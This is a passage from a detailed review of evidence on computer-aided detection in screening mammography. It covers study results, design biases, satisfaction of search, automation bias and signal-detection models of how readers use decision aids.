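Of the 271 radiologists, 82 never used CAD, 82 always did and 107 worked both with and without it. Comparing the 107 radiologists' own results with and without CAD removes differences in skill between people. They caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it, an odds ratio of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Their specificity was 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without. If they had only become slightly stricter about what to flag, and could still tell the cases apart equally well, sensitivity would have fallen to about 88%, so most of the gap must have some other cause.

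Lehman suggested in Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) that radiologists may depend too much on the software and ignore suspicious lesions that it leaves unmarked.

Lehman and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where they say that the result comes from a subgroup analysis and "should be interpreted with caution". The confidence interval almost includes 1. The 107 radiologists used CAD for a median of 93% of their examinations, and only 45,990 of their 383,562 readings were without it. At the cancer rate found in all the mammograms without CAD, those 45,990 readings would include about 226 cancers, and the difference of 6.3 percentage points would amount to about 14 of them.

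Nobody randomly assigned mammograms to be read with or without CAD either. The radiologists worked at some sites with CAD and others without it, and those sites may have differed in patients or equipment. Lehman and colleagues also acknowledge that radiologists may have preferred to use CAD for harder mammograms, which would lower sensitivity with CAD even if the software did no harm.

The size of the gap is another reason to doubt that neglect of unmarked cancers explains all of what Lehman found, though it may have contributed. In the experiments where the same people read with and without marks, their sensitivity to unmarked cancers was two to seven percentage points lower with the marks. If the software leaves a quarter of cancers unmarked, this would lower overall sensitivity by less than two points, and any gain on marked cancers would reduce the loss further. A fall of 6.3 points would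 require a loss of about 25 points on unmarked cancers, which is as large as the loss on images with no marks in Alberdi's 2004 experiment with separate groups. The three American studies cannot settle the question because the researchers did not analyse where the software had put its marks.

### Evidence in favour of CAD

Some earlier studies had found that CAD helped. In 2001 Freer and Ulissey reported on 12,860 women screened in Texas over a year. The radiologist recorded a decision without CAD, then immediately looked at the software's marks and recorded another. With the marks, the number of cancers detected rose by 19.5%, and the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. The share of detected cancers that were at an early stage rose from 73% to 78%. At ordinary detection rates, screening 12,860 women would find about fifty cancers, so CAD led to about eight more cancers being detected and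 about 150 more recalls.

*Screening mammograms* (2006) is a larger study, covering 21,349 mammograms, and reports a smaller gain. Radiologists found 105 cancers on their own and another eight after they saw the software's marks, an increase of 7.6%.

Gromet (2008), in *Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection to Double Reading of Screening Mammograms*, used a different method. His practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, had two radiologists read each mammogram until 2003, when it changed to one radiologist with CAD. He compared 112,413 mammograms from before the change with 118,808 from after it. The same nine radiologists did the first reading in the earlier period and the readings with CAD in the later one. Yee (2008) gives their average experience with CAD as 13,201 mammograms, about sixteen times that of Fenton's readers, and reports these results:

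| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two readers | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| Both readers | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

On these figures, experienced radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was nine percentage points higher with CAD than when they worked as first readers, and they recalled hardly any more women. But the detection rate rose by only 0.08 per 1,000. The total number of cancers, found and missed, fell from about 5.06 per 1,000 to 4.65, calculated by dividing the detection rate by sensitivity. Missed cancers fell by about half, or 0.49 per 1,000. If CAD had turned these misses into detections, the detection rate would have risen by about the same amount. Part of the apparent improvement probably came from fewer cancers among the women in the later period, or from less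 complete records of missed cancers.

The first-reader baseline may also be too low, because a radiologist who knows that a colleague will read the same mammogram may read it less thoroughly than one who works alone. Gromet's comparison with two readers avoids this problem. Recall was significantly lower with CAD than with two readers, and the small difference in sensitivity was not significant.

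The best evidence for CAD comes from a randomized trial of 31,057 women at three screening centres in England, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). Fiona Gilbert, who also led the study of eight British readers and 10,000 old mammograms, organized the trial. Of every 30 women, one had her mammograms double read, one had hers read by a single reader with CAD, and 28 had theirs read both ways. The main comparison was therefore between the two methods on the same mammograms, from about 29,000 women.

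Two readers without CAD found 199 of 227 cancers (87.7%), and one reader with CAD found 198 (87.2%). The recall rate was slightly but significantly higher with CAD (3.9% against 3.4%). Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology* reports from a later analysis that the two methods did not find the same cancers. If the 227 are all the cancers that either method found, each method missed nearly 30 that the other found.

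The trial had no group in which one reader worked without CAD, so it did not directly measure how much the software helped. According to Cardiovascular Business, a second reader normally increases cancer detection by 4% to 13%. At that rate, a single reader without CAD would have found between 78% and 84% of the 227 cancers, and CAD would have added three to ten percentage points. This estimate is rough, since it assumes that the trial's readers gained as much from a second reader as British readers usually do.

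Gilbert's team concluded that CAD could raise detection to the level of two readers where one reader is the norm (Yee (2008), in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*). Most American practices use one reader, yet the consortium's records show no such rise. Fenton's explanation is that radiologists follow the protocol for using CAD in a trial but may not in daily practice (Yee (2011)). American radiologists also recall more women, about 10% compared with fewer than 4% in the British trial, so they may already have recalled many of the women whom CAD would have brought to a British reader's attention.

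### Why the studies disagree

*What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* distinguishes three ways to estimate how well readers do without the software. In a crossover design, such as Taplin's experiment, the same people read the same images with and without the software in separate sessions. With a historical control, researchers use readings from before the software was introduced. In a sequential design, such as Freer and Ulissey's study, readers record one decision before they see the software's marks and another immediately after.

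The sequential design is attractive because the patient, the radiologist and the day are the same for both decisions, so none of them can explain a difference between the two. But like Cole's experiment, it cannot detect a less careful first search, because that would affect both decisions. If radiologists also never drop their own findings, the number of cancers found cannot fall from the first decision to the second.

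A careless first search would even make CAD look better in a sequential study. Suppose the software marks 76 of 100 cancers, and a radiologist without CAD would find 80 of the 100 (61 of the marked cancers and 19 of the unmarked ones). Because she expects the marks, she searches less carefully and finds 57 marked and 17 unmarked cancers, 74 in all. She then checks the marks and finds five more, for a total of 79. The study would record a gain of nearly 7%, although she would have found 80 without the software. These numbers are invented, but the gain is close to the one in *Screening mammograms*.

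The counts in that study would not show such a loss. The 113 cancers were the 105 that radiologists found alone and the eight they added with CAD. The software had correctly marked 86 of the 113. An unmarked cancer that the radiologist overlooked would not be in the total, because nobody had found it. To count such cancers, researchers have to follow the women until a doctor makes the diagnosis, as Fenton and Lehman did through the cancer registries.

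The following table compares the designs used in actual screening.

| Design | Studies | Can it detect a weaker first search? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions before and after the marks | Freer and Ulissey; *Screening mammograms* | No | The first decision may not match ordinary unaided reading |
| Periods before and after adoption | Fenton's seven facilities; Gromet | Yes, if the earlier readers worked alone | Patients, staff and equipment change over time |
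| Readings with and without CAD across sites | Fenton in 2007 and 2011; Lehman and colleagues | Yes | Sites and patients differ |
| Two methods on the same women | Gilbert's trial | Only as part of the net result | No single reader without CAD |

Comparisons between periods or sites include any loss from a weaker search, but they are also confounded by everything else that differs. Fenton's and Lehman's studies adjusted only for recorded differences. A randomized trial comparing single reading with and without CAD, with at least a year of follow-up, would avoid both problems. Gromet thought such a trial would be ethically difficult because some women would have only one reader and no software. But that was ordinary American practice before CAD.

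A reliable test of sensitivity in ordinary screening would also have to be very large. Fenton's team calculated that it would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them with CAD. Even Lehman's study falls short, with fewer than 130,000 mammograms in the smaller group.

Another dispute concerns what the studies should measure. Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, argued that most studies of CAD were invalid and that nobody should use the software to raise the detection rate. In AuntMinnie's *CARS* (2011), he says that users can at best expect to find cancers at an earlier stage. The detection rate is a poor measure because radiologists can find each cancer only once. If CAD allows them to find cancers a year earlier, they will find extra cancers in the first round of screening with CAD, but those cancers will be missing from the next round. After that, detection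 returns to roughly the rate at which new cancers develop, apart from any interval cancers that CAD has prevented.

Nishikawa's point weakens the evidence on both sides. Equal detection rates of 4.1 per 1,000 do not prove CAD was useless, and Freer and Ulissey's gain of 19.5% in one year would not have continued at that level. But the point does not account for the main American results. Lehman and colleagues also counted interval cancers and found no fewer of them with CAD. Fenton and colleagues looked for the benefit Nishikawa expected, smaller and earlier invasive cancers, and did not find it.

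Most of this evidence is compatible with a gain or loss of a few percentage points in sensitivity. The case for either a large benefit or a large harm in American practice is weak. Lehman and colleagues also cite a 2008 meta-analysis of ten screening studies, which concluded that CAD significantly increased recalls without significantly improving detection.

### Payment and continued use

In 2001, before any of the large studies, Congress required Medicare to pay for CAD. After Fenton's first paper in 2007, private insurers threatened to stop paying or to pay less, according to Yee (2008). UnitedHealthcare considered a cut that October and postponed its decision in November. In 2008, supporters of CAD cited Gromet's results as a rebuttal.

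Fenton's team estimated that universal use of the software would add $550 million a year to the national cost of mammography, an increase of 18%. They also estimated that for every additional cancer found, 156 women without cancer would be recalled and 14 would have an unnecessary biopsy (NIH). These last two figures assume that the software really did increase sensitivity, which was uncertain. If it didn't, the extra recalls led to no additional cancers being found.

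CAD spread despite the studies. In the consortium's registries, the share of screening mammograms that were both digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. Part of this rise came from digital mammography replacing film. In an editorial on Fenton's 2011 paper, the biostatistician Donald Berry wrote that CAD was popular partly because manufacturers built it into digital equipment. Another reason was money, since Medicare paid $16.50 for each use in 2008. Berry also thought that radiologists found the marks comforting, even where the comfort was misplaced, and that CAD might help them defend a malpractice suit, though he warned that it could also count against them (The Hospitalist).

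By 2015 Medicare's payment for CAD had fallen to about $7. Lehman and colleagues acknowledged that CAD might still help radiologists find faint calcifications faster, or improve accuracy if they were properly trained to use it. But they saw no reason to pay extra for it, and an editorial published with their paper concluded that Medicare should stop paying for it.

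## Why do unmarked lesions get missed, and is this satisfaction of search?

Readers in several experiments caught fewer of the unmarked cancers with CAD than without it. Satisfaction of search, a long-known error in which a radiologist finds one abnormality and then misses another, can explain at most part of this effect. For it to apply here, a CAD mark would have to take the place of the first abnormality, but the largest drop in detection was on images with no mark at all.

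### Testing with a decoy

*Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review of errors in mammography, describes a typical case. A 48-year-old woman had a lump in her right breast, and her mammogram showed a tumour there. It also showed an asymmetry in the left breast, which the reader overlooked. After a CT scan, doctors found that the asymmetry was a second cancer.

In the 1960s Tuddenham and Smith proposed that radiologists become "satisfied" once they have found a meaning for an image, and so stop searching too early. Nobody tested this for about thirty years, according to Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*. They cite an estimate that subsequent search misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error.

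Satisfaction of search is hard to measure in ordinary cases. In bone X-rays with several abnormalities, Ashman and colleagues found that readers detected about 78% of first findings but only about 40% of second and third ones. Readers may have missed the later findings more often simply because they were fainter.

Kevin Berbaum and colleagues at the University of Iowa avoided this problem by adding a simulated lung nodule to copies of chest X-rays, some of which showed a real abnormality such as a broken rib. Radiologists read each X-ray with and without the nodule. Since the real abnormality was identical in both versions, any consistent change in how often they reported it must have come from the nodule.

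In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) repeated the test with 20 radiologists and 64 digital images, and reanalysed the group's experiments from 1990 and 2000. The rates below are midpoints between each reader's strictest and most lenient confidence ratings.

| | Without added nodule | With added nodule |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 and 2000: real abnormalities reported | 52.0% | 45.4% |
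| 1990 and 2000: false reports (other than nodules) | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| 2015: real abnormalities reported | 34.6% | 29.0% |
| 2015: false reports (other than nodules) | 11.5% | 7.5% |

Readers reported six or seven percentage points fewer of the real abnormalities when there was a nodule. In the older experiments, they became less accurate and less willing to report. In the 2015 experiment, accuracy did not fall (p = 0.93). The figures in the table give a d′ of 0.80 without the nodule and 0.89 with it, while the criterion c rises from 0.80 to 1.00. Radiologists could still tell abnormal images from normal ones, but once they had a nodule to report, they wanted more evidence before reporting anything else. The researchers do not know why the effect changed, but suggest that radiologists' training and practice may have changed.

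The newer pattern has appeared more than once. Krupinski found in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* that added nodules reduced correct reports from 39% to 33% and false reports from 10% to 5%.

Psychologists have found similar errors in people with no medical training who search for letters on a screen. They call these errors "subsequent search misses", a name that leaves the cause open. Some of these results may be artefacts of the way the errors are calculated. Suppose that people find any given target 80% of the time, and that finding one has no effect on finding another. When there are two targets, they will find both 64% of the time and at least one 96% of the time. They will therefore find the other target in only 67% (64 out of 96) of the trials where they find at least one, which looks like a drop from 80%. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020),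 in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that the usual calculation is biased. When they corrected it in two of their own data sets, the effect was no longer significant. Berbaum's comparisons avoid the bias in this example because they include every reading of the real abnormality, whether or not the reader found the nodule.

### Does the search really stop?

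If Tuddenham and Smith were right, readers who find one abnormality should spend less time on the rest of the image. In an early experiment by Berbaum's group, radiologists spent as long on films with a nodule as on films without one, yet missed more of the real abnormalities when there was a nodule. Berbaum also tracked readers' eyes in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*. Readers looked at the abnormalities they missed for 7.8 seconds when there was a nodule and 7.45 seconds when there was not, so they had not stopped searching before reaching them.

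However, a similar total time does not rule out a shorter search. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of chest CT scans, which consist of many slices. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the others, so the total hardly changed. Most of these readers were still in training.

Hollingworth and colleagues hid semi-transparent faces in pictures of forests, as a stand-in for lesions in dense tissue. Each picture had an easy face, a difficult face, both or neither, and participants had an average of 30 seconds per picture. Both the 60 untrained participants and a smaller group of radiologists missed more of the difficult faces when the picture also had an easy one. They tended to stop searching early after finding an easy face, and those who stopped soonest had the largest increase in misses.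 In an earlier experiment that Adamo and colleagues review, the time people spent searching after the first target predicted their misses even after the researchers accounted for how well each person sustained attention. This suggests that the link between stopping early and missing targets is not just due to some people being less diligent in general.

Finding one target may also prime people to look for others like it. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 kinds of target, people missed fewer second targets when they resembled the first. The first target may also take up attention and memory, since people missed fewer second targets when the experimenters removed the first from the screen. Adamo and colleagues conclude that no single explanation accounts for all the results. But all of these explanations require the person to have found a first target.

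### Satisfaction of search with CAD

In 2007 Berbaum's group tested whether CAD could prevent satisfaction of search. Sixteen readers viewed 57 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the X-rays also showed a real abnormality. A simulated CAD system marked every added nodule and nothing else. Readers had to accept or reject the mark before describing any other abnormalities.

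The marks helped readers find the nodules, with 49 reported compared with 43 in an earlier experiment without marks, but did not help with anything else. The area under the curve for the real abnormalities fell from 0.68 without a nodule to 0.65 with one, about the same loss as in the earlier experiments. The evidence for this fall is weak because the fall was significant only in a one-tailed test, which checks for a change in one direction.

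Readers also seemed stricter about reporting the other abnormalities than readers in the earlier experiments were (p = 0.052). The researchers thought these readers might have searched less for those abnormalities. But in the 2015 experiment, readers became stricter while searching just as thoroughly.

The X-rays without a nodule had no mark, and readers did slightly better on them. This seems to be the opposite of Alberdi's 2004 result, where readers with CAD did worst on cancers in images with no mark. The results probably differ because the chest system searched only for nodules, so the absence of a mark gave readers no information about a broken rib. Mammography software searches for the same cancers as the reader, who can easily take the absence of a mark as evidence that there is no cancer. The chest experiment is therefore a good test of satisfaction of search but a poor guide to unmarked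 cancers in mammography.

### Misses without a first finding

Satisfaction of search cannot occur in an experiment with at most one target per image. In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) asked 47 untrained observers to look for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. Each image contained at most one T. An aid marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls, and the researchers recorded observers' eye movements.

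In the first of two experiments, where the T was hard to find, observers caught 81% of the targets without the aid. With it, they caught 97% of the marked targets but only 56% of the unmarked ones, 25 percentage points below the unaided rate. Overall sensitivity still rose to about 87% because the aid marked three-quarters of the targets.

Observers took as long with the aid as without it, but with the aid there were more unmarked targets that they never looked at. They must have spent that time elsewhere in the image, perhaps on the marked letters. Nobody could have stopped because they had found a real first target, though an observer could have mistaken a marked L for the target and stopped there.

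In the second experiment, the T was easy to find but hard to identify, and the loss on unmarked targets was not significant. This suggests that the aid interfered with finding targets more than with judging them. But the experiment had so few observers that it could have missed a moderate loss. The task was also much simpler than reading a mammogram, so the 25-point loss does not estimate what radiologists would lose.

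The way researchers count missed cancers in mammography is another reason to doubt that satisfaction of search is the main cause. In Alberdi's experiments, a miss meant that the reader did not recall a woman who had cancer. A reader who had found something else suspicious would normally have recalled her, so the case would have counted as caught. Satisfaction of search could cause a miss only if the reader had judged the first finding harmless.

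Satisfaction of search would more usually lead to a recall for the wrong reason, where the reader points to a harmless spot and overlooks the cancer. In the British trial, such recalls were equally common with and without CAD, so there was no sign that the marks made this error more frequent.

Satisfaction of search may still lead readers to miss individual signs of cancer. Many of the cancers in the trial had more than one sign, and a reader who found a marked sign may have stopped before noting an unmarked one. This could partly explain why readers noted fewer of the unmarked signs with CAD, but in these cases the reader would probably still have recalled the woman because of the marked sign.

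### Automation bias

Alberdi and colleagues suggested that their 2004 result was a case of automation bias, the tendency to make errors by following an automated aid. They drew on experiments in which students monitored simulated aircraft systems with a computer's help. When the computer failed to report a problem, the students often failed to act on it, which psychologists call an omission error. A reader who passes a cancer because the software has not marked it also makes an omission error.

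The term describes the error but does not explain how it happens. Alberdi and colleagues propose two explanations. The software marks most healthy mammograms, so one with no marks seems unusually safe, and readers may pay less attention to it or stop before searching all of it. Alternatively, readers may notice the lesion, be unsure about it, and take the lack of a mark as reassurance. They would then be using CAD to judge lesions, which is not its purpose. Whether that is unreasonable depends on how often the software is wrong.

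Some evidence suggests that readers use marks this way. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes research in which readers were more likely to recall women when CAD marked areas without cancer, and a mark made them more suspicious of the marked area. If a mark increases suspicion, its absence may well reduce it.

Alberdi and colleagues also looked at healthy cases in the British trial that readers had been unsure about without CAD. With CAD, the same readers tended to move closer to a clear decision not to recall. An unsure reader has presumably noticed something, so this suggests that CAD reassured readers about what they had seen. In these cases the reassurance was correct. The researchers saw no such shift for cancers.

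The explanation for the loss also depends on whether readers looked at the films or the marks first. If they examined the films first, as instructed, they finished searching before they knew whether there were any marks. Expecting marks might have made them search less carefully, but this would have affected all the cases, not just those without marks. A loss concentrated on images with no mark would then have to come from readers dismissing what they had already seen. But readers had the printout with them and could have looked at it first, in which case a shorter search would explain the loss just as well.

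### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without an aid. Kunar, Watson and colleagues, in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, cite a 2005 experiment in which people looked for a tool among overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did. In later work, people's ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) stayed the same, but they needed stronger evidence before reporting a target (a stricter criterion), and eye-tracking showed that they often stopped searching before they had looked at the target.

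It is less certain that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. In one study, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into a screening service's normal workload over six months, and readers missed more of them than when cancers were common. Other clinical studies found little or no effect.

Kunar and colleagues tested CAD with rare targets. Participants without radiology training searched real mammograms, and the researchers had pasted a cancer into some of them. The CAD mark was a red box, visible from the start. Of every 100 images with a cancer, 60 had a box around it, 20 had a box somewhere else and 20 had no box. About a quarter of the healthy images had a box. In one experiment the participants looked for a single cancer they had already seen, and in another they looked for a range of masses, some cancerous and some benign. The table gives the share of cancers they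 missed.

| | One known cancer, in 50% of images | One known cancer, in 2% of images | Varied masses, in 50% of images | Varied masses, in 2% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Box only in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% | 24.8% | 24.4% |
| No box | 1.7% | 25.8% | 13.5% | 16.3% |

When participants were looking for one known cancer, they missed hardly any if half of the images contained a cancer. When only 2% did, they missed a quarter of the cancers on images with no box. They had good reason to expect no cancer on those images, because only 20 of the 3,750 contained one, or about one in 190, compared with about one in 16 of the images with a box.

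The response times suggest that participants gave up too soon. When cancers were rare and an image had no box, they took an average of 0.67 seconds to pass a healthy image and 1.09 seconds to find a cancer. They therefore tended to move on before they would usually have found a cancer.

With varied masses, a box in the wrong place did more harm than no box. A stricter criterion for reporting a mass cannot explain this, because the misplaced boxes made participants more willing to report one. When masses were rare, participants wrongly reported one on 47% of the healthy images with a box and 32% of those without. The misplaced boxes probably drew participants' attention away from the cancer. Rarity made little difference in this experiment, perhaps because participants thought they were seeing masses much more often than they were.

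These comparisons cover different kinds of mark, and nobody in either experiment searched without CAD. Similar experiments by Kunar and colleagues without boxes give a rough baseline. When cancers were rare, participants without CAD missed 10.2% in the task with one known cancer and 20.0% in the task with varied masses. Compared with those rates, the miss rate when a box was missing was 16 percentage points higher in the simple task but 4 points lower in the varied one. The varied task is more like a radiologist's work, but these participants were so poor at it that we should not rely heavily on either figure.

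Cancers are far rarer in actual screening than in the British trial or Taplin's experiment, so the loss on unmarked cancers could be greater than the two to seven points in those experiments. But this rarity also affects readers without CAD. CAD does extra harm only if the absence of a mark makes readers stop searching even earlier or demand even more evidence.

### Telling the explanations apart

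Researchers who study reading errors use eye movements to separate lesions the reader never looked at from lesions the reader looked at but did not report. The explanations discussed above predict different eye movements and losses on different images.

| Explanation | Where the reader looks | Where the loss should appear |
|---|---|---|
| A first finding leads the reader to miss a second | At the first finding, and perhaps at the cancer too | Images on which the reader has found another abnormality |
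| The reader stops early because there is no mark | Never at the cancer | Images with no mark |
| The reader sees the cancer but dismisses it because it is unmarked | At the cancer, often for some time | Any image with an unmarked cancer |
| False marks draw the reader's attention away | Mostly at the marks | Images with marks only in the wrong place |

In Drew's first experiment, observers never looked at many of the targets they missed, which fits an incomplete search or distraction by false marks. In Alberdi's 2004 experiment, false marks cannot have caused the loss on images with no marks, but they may have contributed to the smaller loss on images with misplaced marks. There are probably several causes, and their relative importance may depend on whether the lesion is hard to find or hard to judge.

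Reading time alone is not enough to choose between them. Drew's observers took the same time with and without the aid but looked in different places. In a British eye-tracking study of colon CT scans, CAD drew radiologists' attention to polyps sooner but lengthened the whole reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015). A reader who takes longer may be spending the extra time on the marks.

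The British mammography experiments recorded readers' decisions and the places they pointed to, but not where they looked. The researchers therefore could not distinguish a reader who never looked at an unmarked cancer from one who looked at it and judged it harmless. That would require tracking radiologists' eyes while they read the same unmarked cancers with and without CAD. The researchers would also need to control when the marks appear, to know whether a reader finished searching before seeing that there was no mark.

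## How can software that finds real cancers leave overall accuracy unchanged?

Readers who miss more of the unmarked cancers may still catch more cancers in total, because the software marks most of them. The result depends on how much readers gain on marked cancers, how much they lose on unmarked ones, and how many there are of each. If the software marks a share m of the cancers, then

sensitivity with the aid = m × (sensitivity on marked cancers) + (1 − m) × (sensitivity on unmarked cancers)

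In the letter search by Drew and colleagues, the aid marked 75% of the targets. The formula gives 0.75 × 97 + 0.25 × 56, or about 87%, compared with 81% without the aid.

Observers' sensitivity therefore rose by 16 percentage points on marked targets and fell by 25 on unmarked ones. If m is the share of targets the aid marks, the two effects cancel when 16m = 25(1 − m), which gives m = 25/41, or about 61%. An aid that marked a smaller share would have lowered overall sensitivity.

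This calculation assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same whatever share of targets the aid marks, which is unlikely. The more targets an aid catches, the more reason people have to trust an unmarked image, so they would probably miss a larger share of the targets it leaves unmarked.

With mammograms, the software tends to leave the harder cancers unmarked, so the gain on marked cancers and the loss on unmarked ones have different baselines. In the British trial, readers with CAD caught 1.6 percentage points more of the correctly marked cancers and 2.3 points fewer of the others. The software marked about three-quarters of the cancers, so the net gain was about 0.6 points (0.75 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 2.3), far too small for the trial to detect. The radiologists in Taplin's study gained 0.4 points on marked lesions and lost 7.3 on unmarked ones. With effects of that size, the software would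 have to mark about 95% of the visible cancers for the gains to offset the losses.

### Catching more without discriminating better

Drew's observers caught more targets with the aid, but they also reported more targets that weren't there. Specificity fell from 91% to 88% and d′ rose only from 2.20 to 2.26, though neither change was significant.

Observers could have caught more targets without the aid by requiring less evidence before reporting one. With a d′ of 2.20 and a specificity of 88%, they would have caught about 85%. Greater willingness to report a target could therefore account for about four of the six percentage points they gained.

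This explains why the researchers, quoted in Ridley's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, said that the benefit for marked targets was "roughly balanced" by the loss for unmarked ones. That is true of discrimination, which hardly changed, but not of sensitivity, because the marked targets added 12 points to the total and the unmarked ones took away only about 6.

### What a second source of evidence should add

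An aid that carries real information ought to improve discrimination. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculate by how much. Suppose that a person and an aid judge the same event, and that their errors are independent. If the aid reports exactly how strong its evidence is, and the person gives each source the right weight, the best possible result is

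d′ (combined) = √(d′ (person)² + d′ (aid)²)

With two sources that each have a d′ of 1, the combined d′ is 1.41. Most aids report less than this, because they only give an alert or stay silent. A weak alert then looks the same as a strong one, and some of the information is lost. For such aids, Meyer and Kuchar found that a close approximation to the best result is

d′ (combined) = √(d′ (person)² + d′ (aid)² − 0.3 × d′ (person) × d′ (aid))

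Two sources that each have a d′ of 1 now give a combined d′ of only about 1.3. The gain is largest when the person and the aid are about equally good. If the person has a d′ of 1 and the aid only 0.5, the best possible combined d′ is about 1.08, so even an ideal user would hardly benefit.

These formulas don't apply directly to Drew's experiment, because the aid's d′ and the observers' d′ measure different things. The aid marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls, which gives it a d′ of 1.95 for separating one letter from the other. The observers' d′ of 2.20 describes how well they separated images with a T from images without one. An image contains many letters, and each L is another chance for a false mark. Combining the two figures with the second formula therefore gives a misleading prediction of about 2.7, far above the 2.26 the observers achieved with the aid.

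If an image has 20 letters and none is a T, the chance that the aid marks at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If one is a T, the chance is 97%. Someone who knew only whether the image had a mark would have a d′ of about 0.66, and giving that information to an observer with a d′ of 2.20 would bring almost no benefit.

That calculation is too pessimistic because it ignores where the marks are. Meyer and Kuchar describe a 1977 experiment in which people searched for a longer line among 16 lines in four groups, and a cue helped them only when it indicated the group. The best possible d′ in Drew's experiment must therefore be higher than the 20-letter example suggests, but neither formula gives its value.

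Another problem in mammography is that the software's errors are not independent of the radiologist's. Both examine the same image, and a faint tumour is hard for either to detect. Unaided readers in the British trial caught most of the cancers that the software marked correctly and missed most of those it did not. Many of the software's correct marks were therefore on cancers that readers could already see, so even perfect use of CAD would improve accuracy by less than the formulas predict.

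### When a missing mark is a reason for doubt

If an aid is informative, a missing mark is evidence too. Drew's aid marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls, so a mark multiplies the odds that a letter is a T by 0.75/0.10, or 7.5. A missing mark multiplies them by 0.25/0.90, or about 0.28. An observer who thinks a blurred letter is equally likely to be a T or an L should raise the probability of a T to 88% if the letter is marked and lower it to 22% if it isn't.

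An ideal user therefore demands more evidence for an unmarked place and less for a marked one. Meyer and Kuchar give an example in which the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1, half of the events are signals (the events to be detected), and missing a signal is twice as bad as a false alarm. We can use the cutoffs they calculate to work out how often an ideal user would report a signal.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
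|---|---|---|
| Signals that the aid flags (79% of signals) | 88% | 97% |
| Signals that the aid does not flag (21%) | 88% | 57% |
| All signals | 88% | 88% |
| Non-signals wrongly reported | 58% | 45% |

The ideal user's detection rate for unflagged signals falls by 31 percentage points, more than in Drew's experiment. Yet this is the best possible use of the aid. Overall, the user catches as many signals as before with far fewer false alarms, and d′ rises from 1 to about 1.3.

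Readers who miss more unmarked cancers are therefore not necessarily using CAD badly. People use an aid badly when it gives them new information and they discriminate no better overall than before. By that standard, Drew's observers probably used their aid poorly, though a study of that size could have missed a modest improvement. They also failed to look at many of the unmarked targets. People can reasonably demand stronger evidence before reporting a target in an unmarked place, but they have to look there to get any evidence.

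A missing CAD mark is stronger evidence against cancer for microcalcifications than for masses, because CAD marks at least 98% of malignant microcalcifications but only 75% to 89% of other cancers. If CAD leaves nearly all healthy spots unmarked, a missing mark multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.02 or less for a suspicious cluster of microcalcifications, but by 0.11 to 0.25 for a suspicious mass. The true figures are probably closer to 1, because CAD is more likely to mark a healthy spot if the spot also looks suspicious to a radiologist. Radiologists who learn from calcifications to trust a missing mark will trust it too much on masses.

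The rule that radiologists must not drop a finding because the software left it unmarked forbids this kind of adjustment altogether. A missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall, which is a reason to demand less evidence everywhere, but not to treat marked and unmarked places alike. In Meyer and Kuchar's model, the ideal difference between the two cutoffs depends only on how informative the aid is, not on how harmful each kind of error is. A better reason for the rule is that readers cannot judge how informative a missing mark is.

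### How people respond to warnings

Experiments on warnings suggest that people are bad at judging this. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), participants ran a simulated production process using a continuous reading and a red or green warning light. They gave the light more weight when it was more informative, but adjusted too little. They also kept responding to the light when it was unrelated to the state of the system.

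Meyer's results suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, call them compliance, the tendency to act when there is an alert, and reliance, the tendency not to act when there is none. Drew's observers did better on marked targets because of compliance and worse on unmarked ones partly because of reliance. An aid can therefore change compliance and reliance separately, and average accuracy over all targets would hide those changes.

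Meyer and Kuchar also modelled the effect of giving an aid the wrong weight. People lose almost nothing by giving a poor aid too little weight, but may do worse than they would alone if they give it too much. In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar review, people generally gave too much weight to useless aids and too little to good ones. An exception was an early study in which people listened for a faint sound with the help of a visual cue. When the cue was highly accurate, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, although the sound was still the better source. This resembles the incomplete search in Drew's experiment.

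People can use an aid badly even when they don't have to search. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked participants whether images made of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. They told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time and, after every image, whether their own answer was correct. In three experiments with about 36 to 40 people each, the aid raised participants' sensitivity (d′) by 0.48 to 0.58. An ideal user of the same yes-or-no advice would have gained at least 0.65 more. Participants would probably have done better by copying the aid, which had a d′ of 3. They did no better when the aid also showed a rating of how strong its evidence was.

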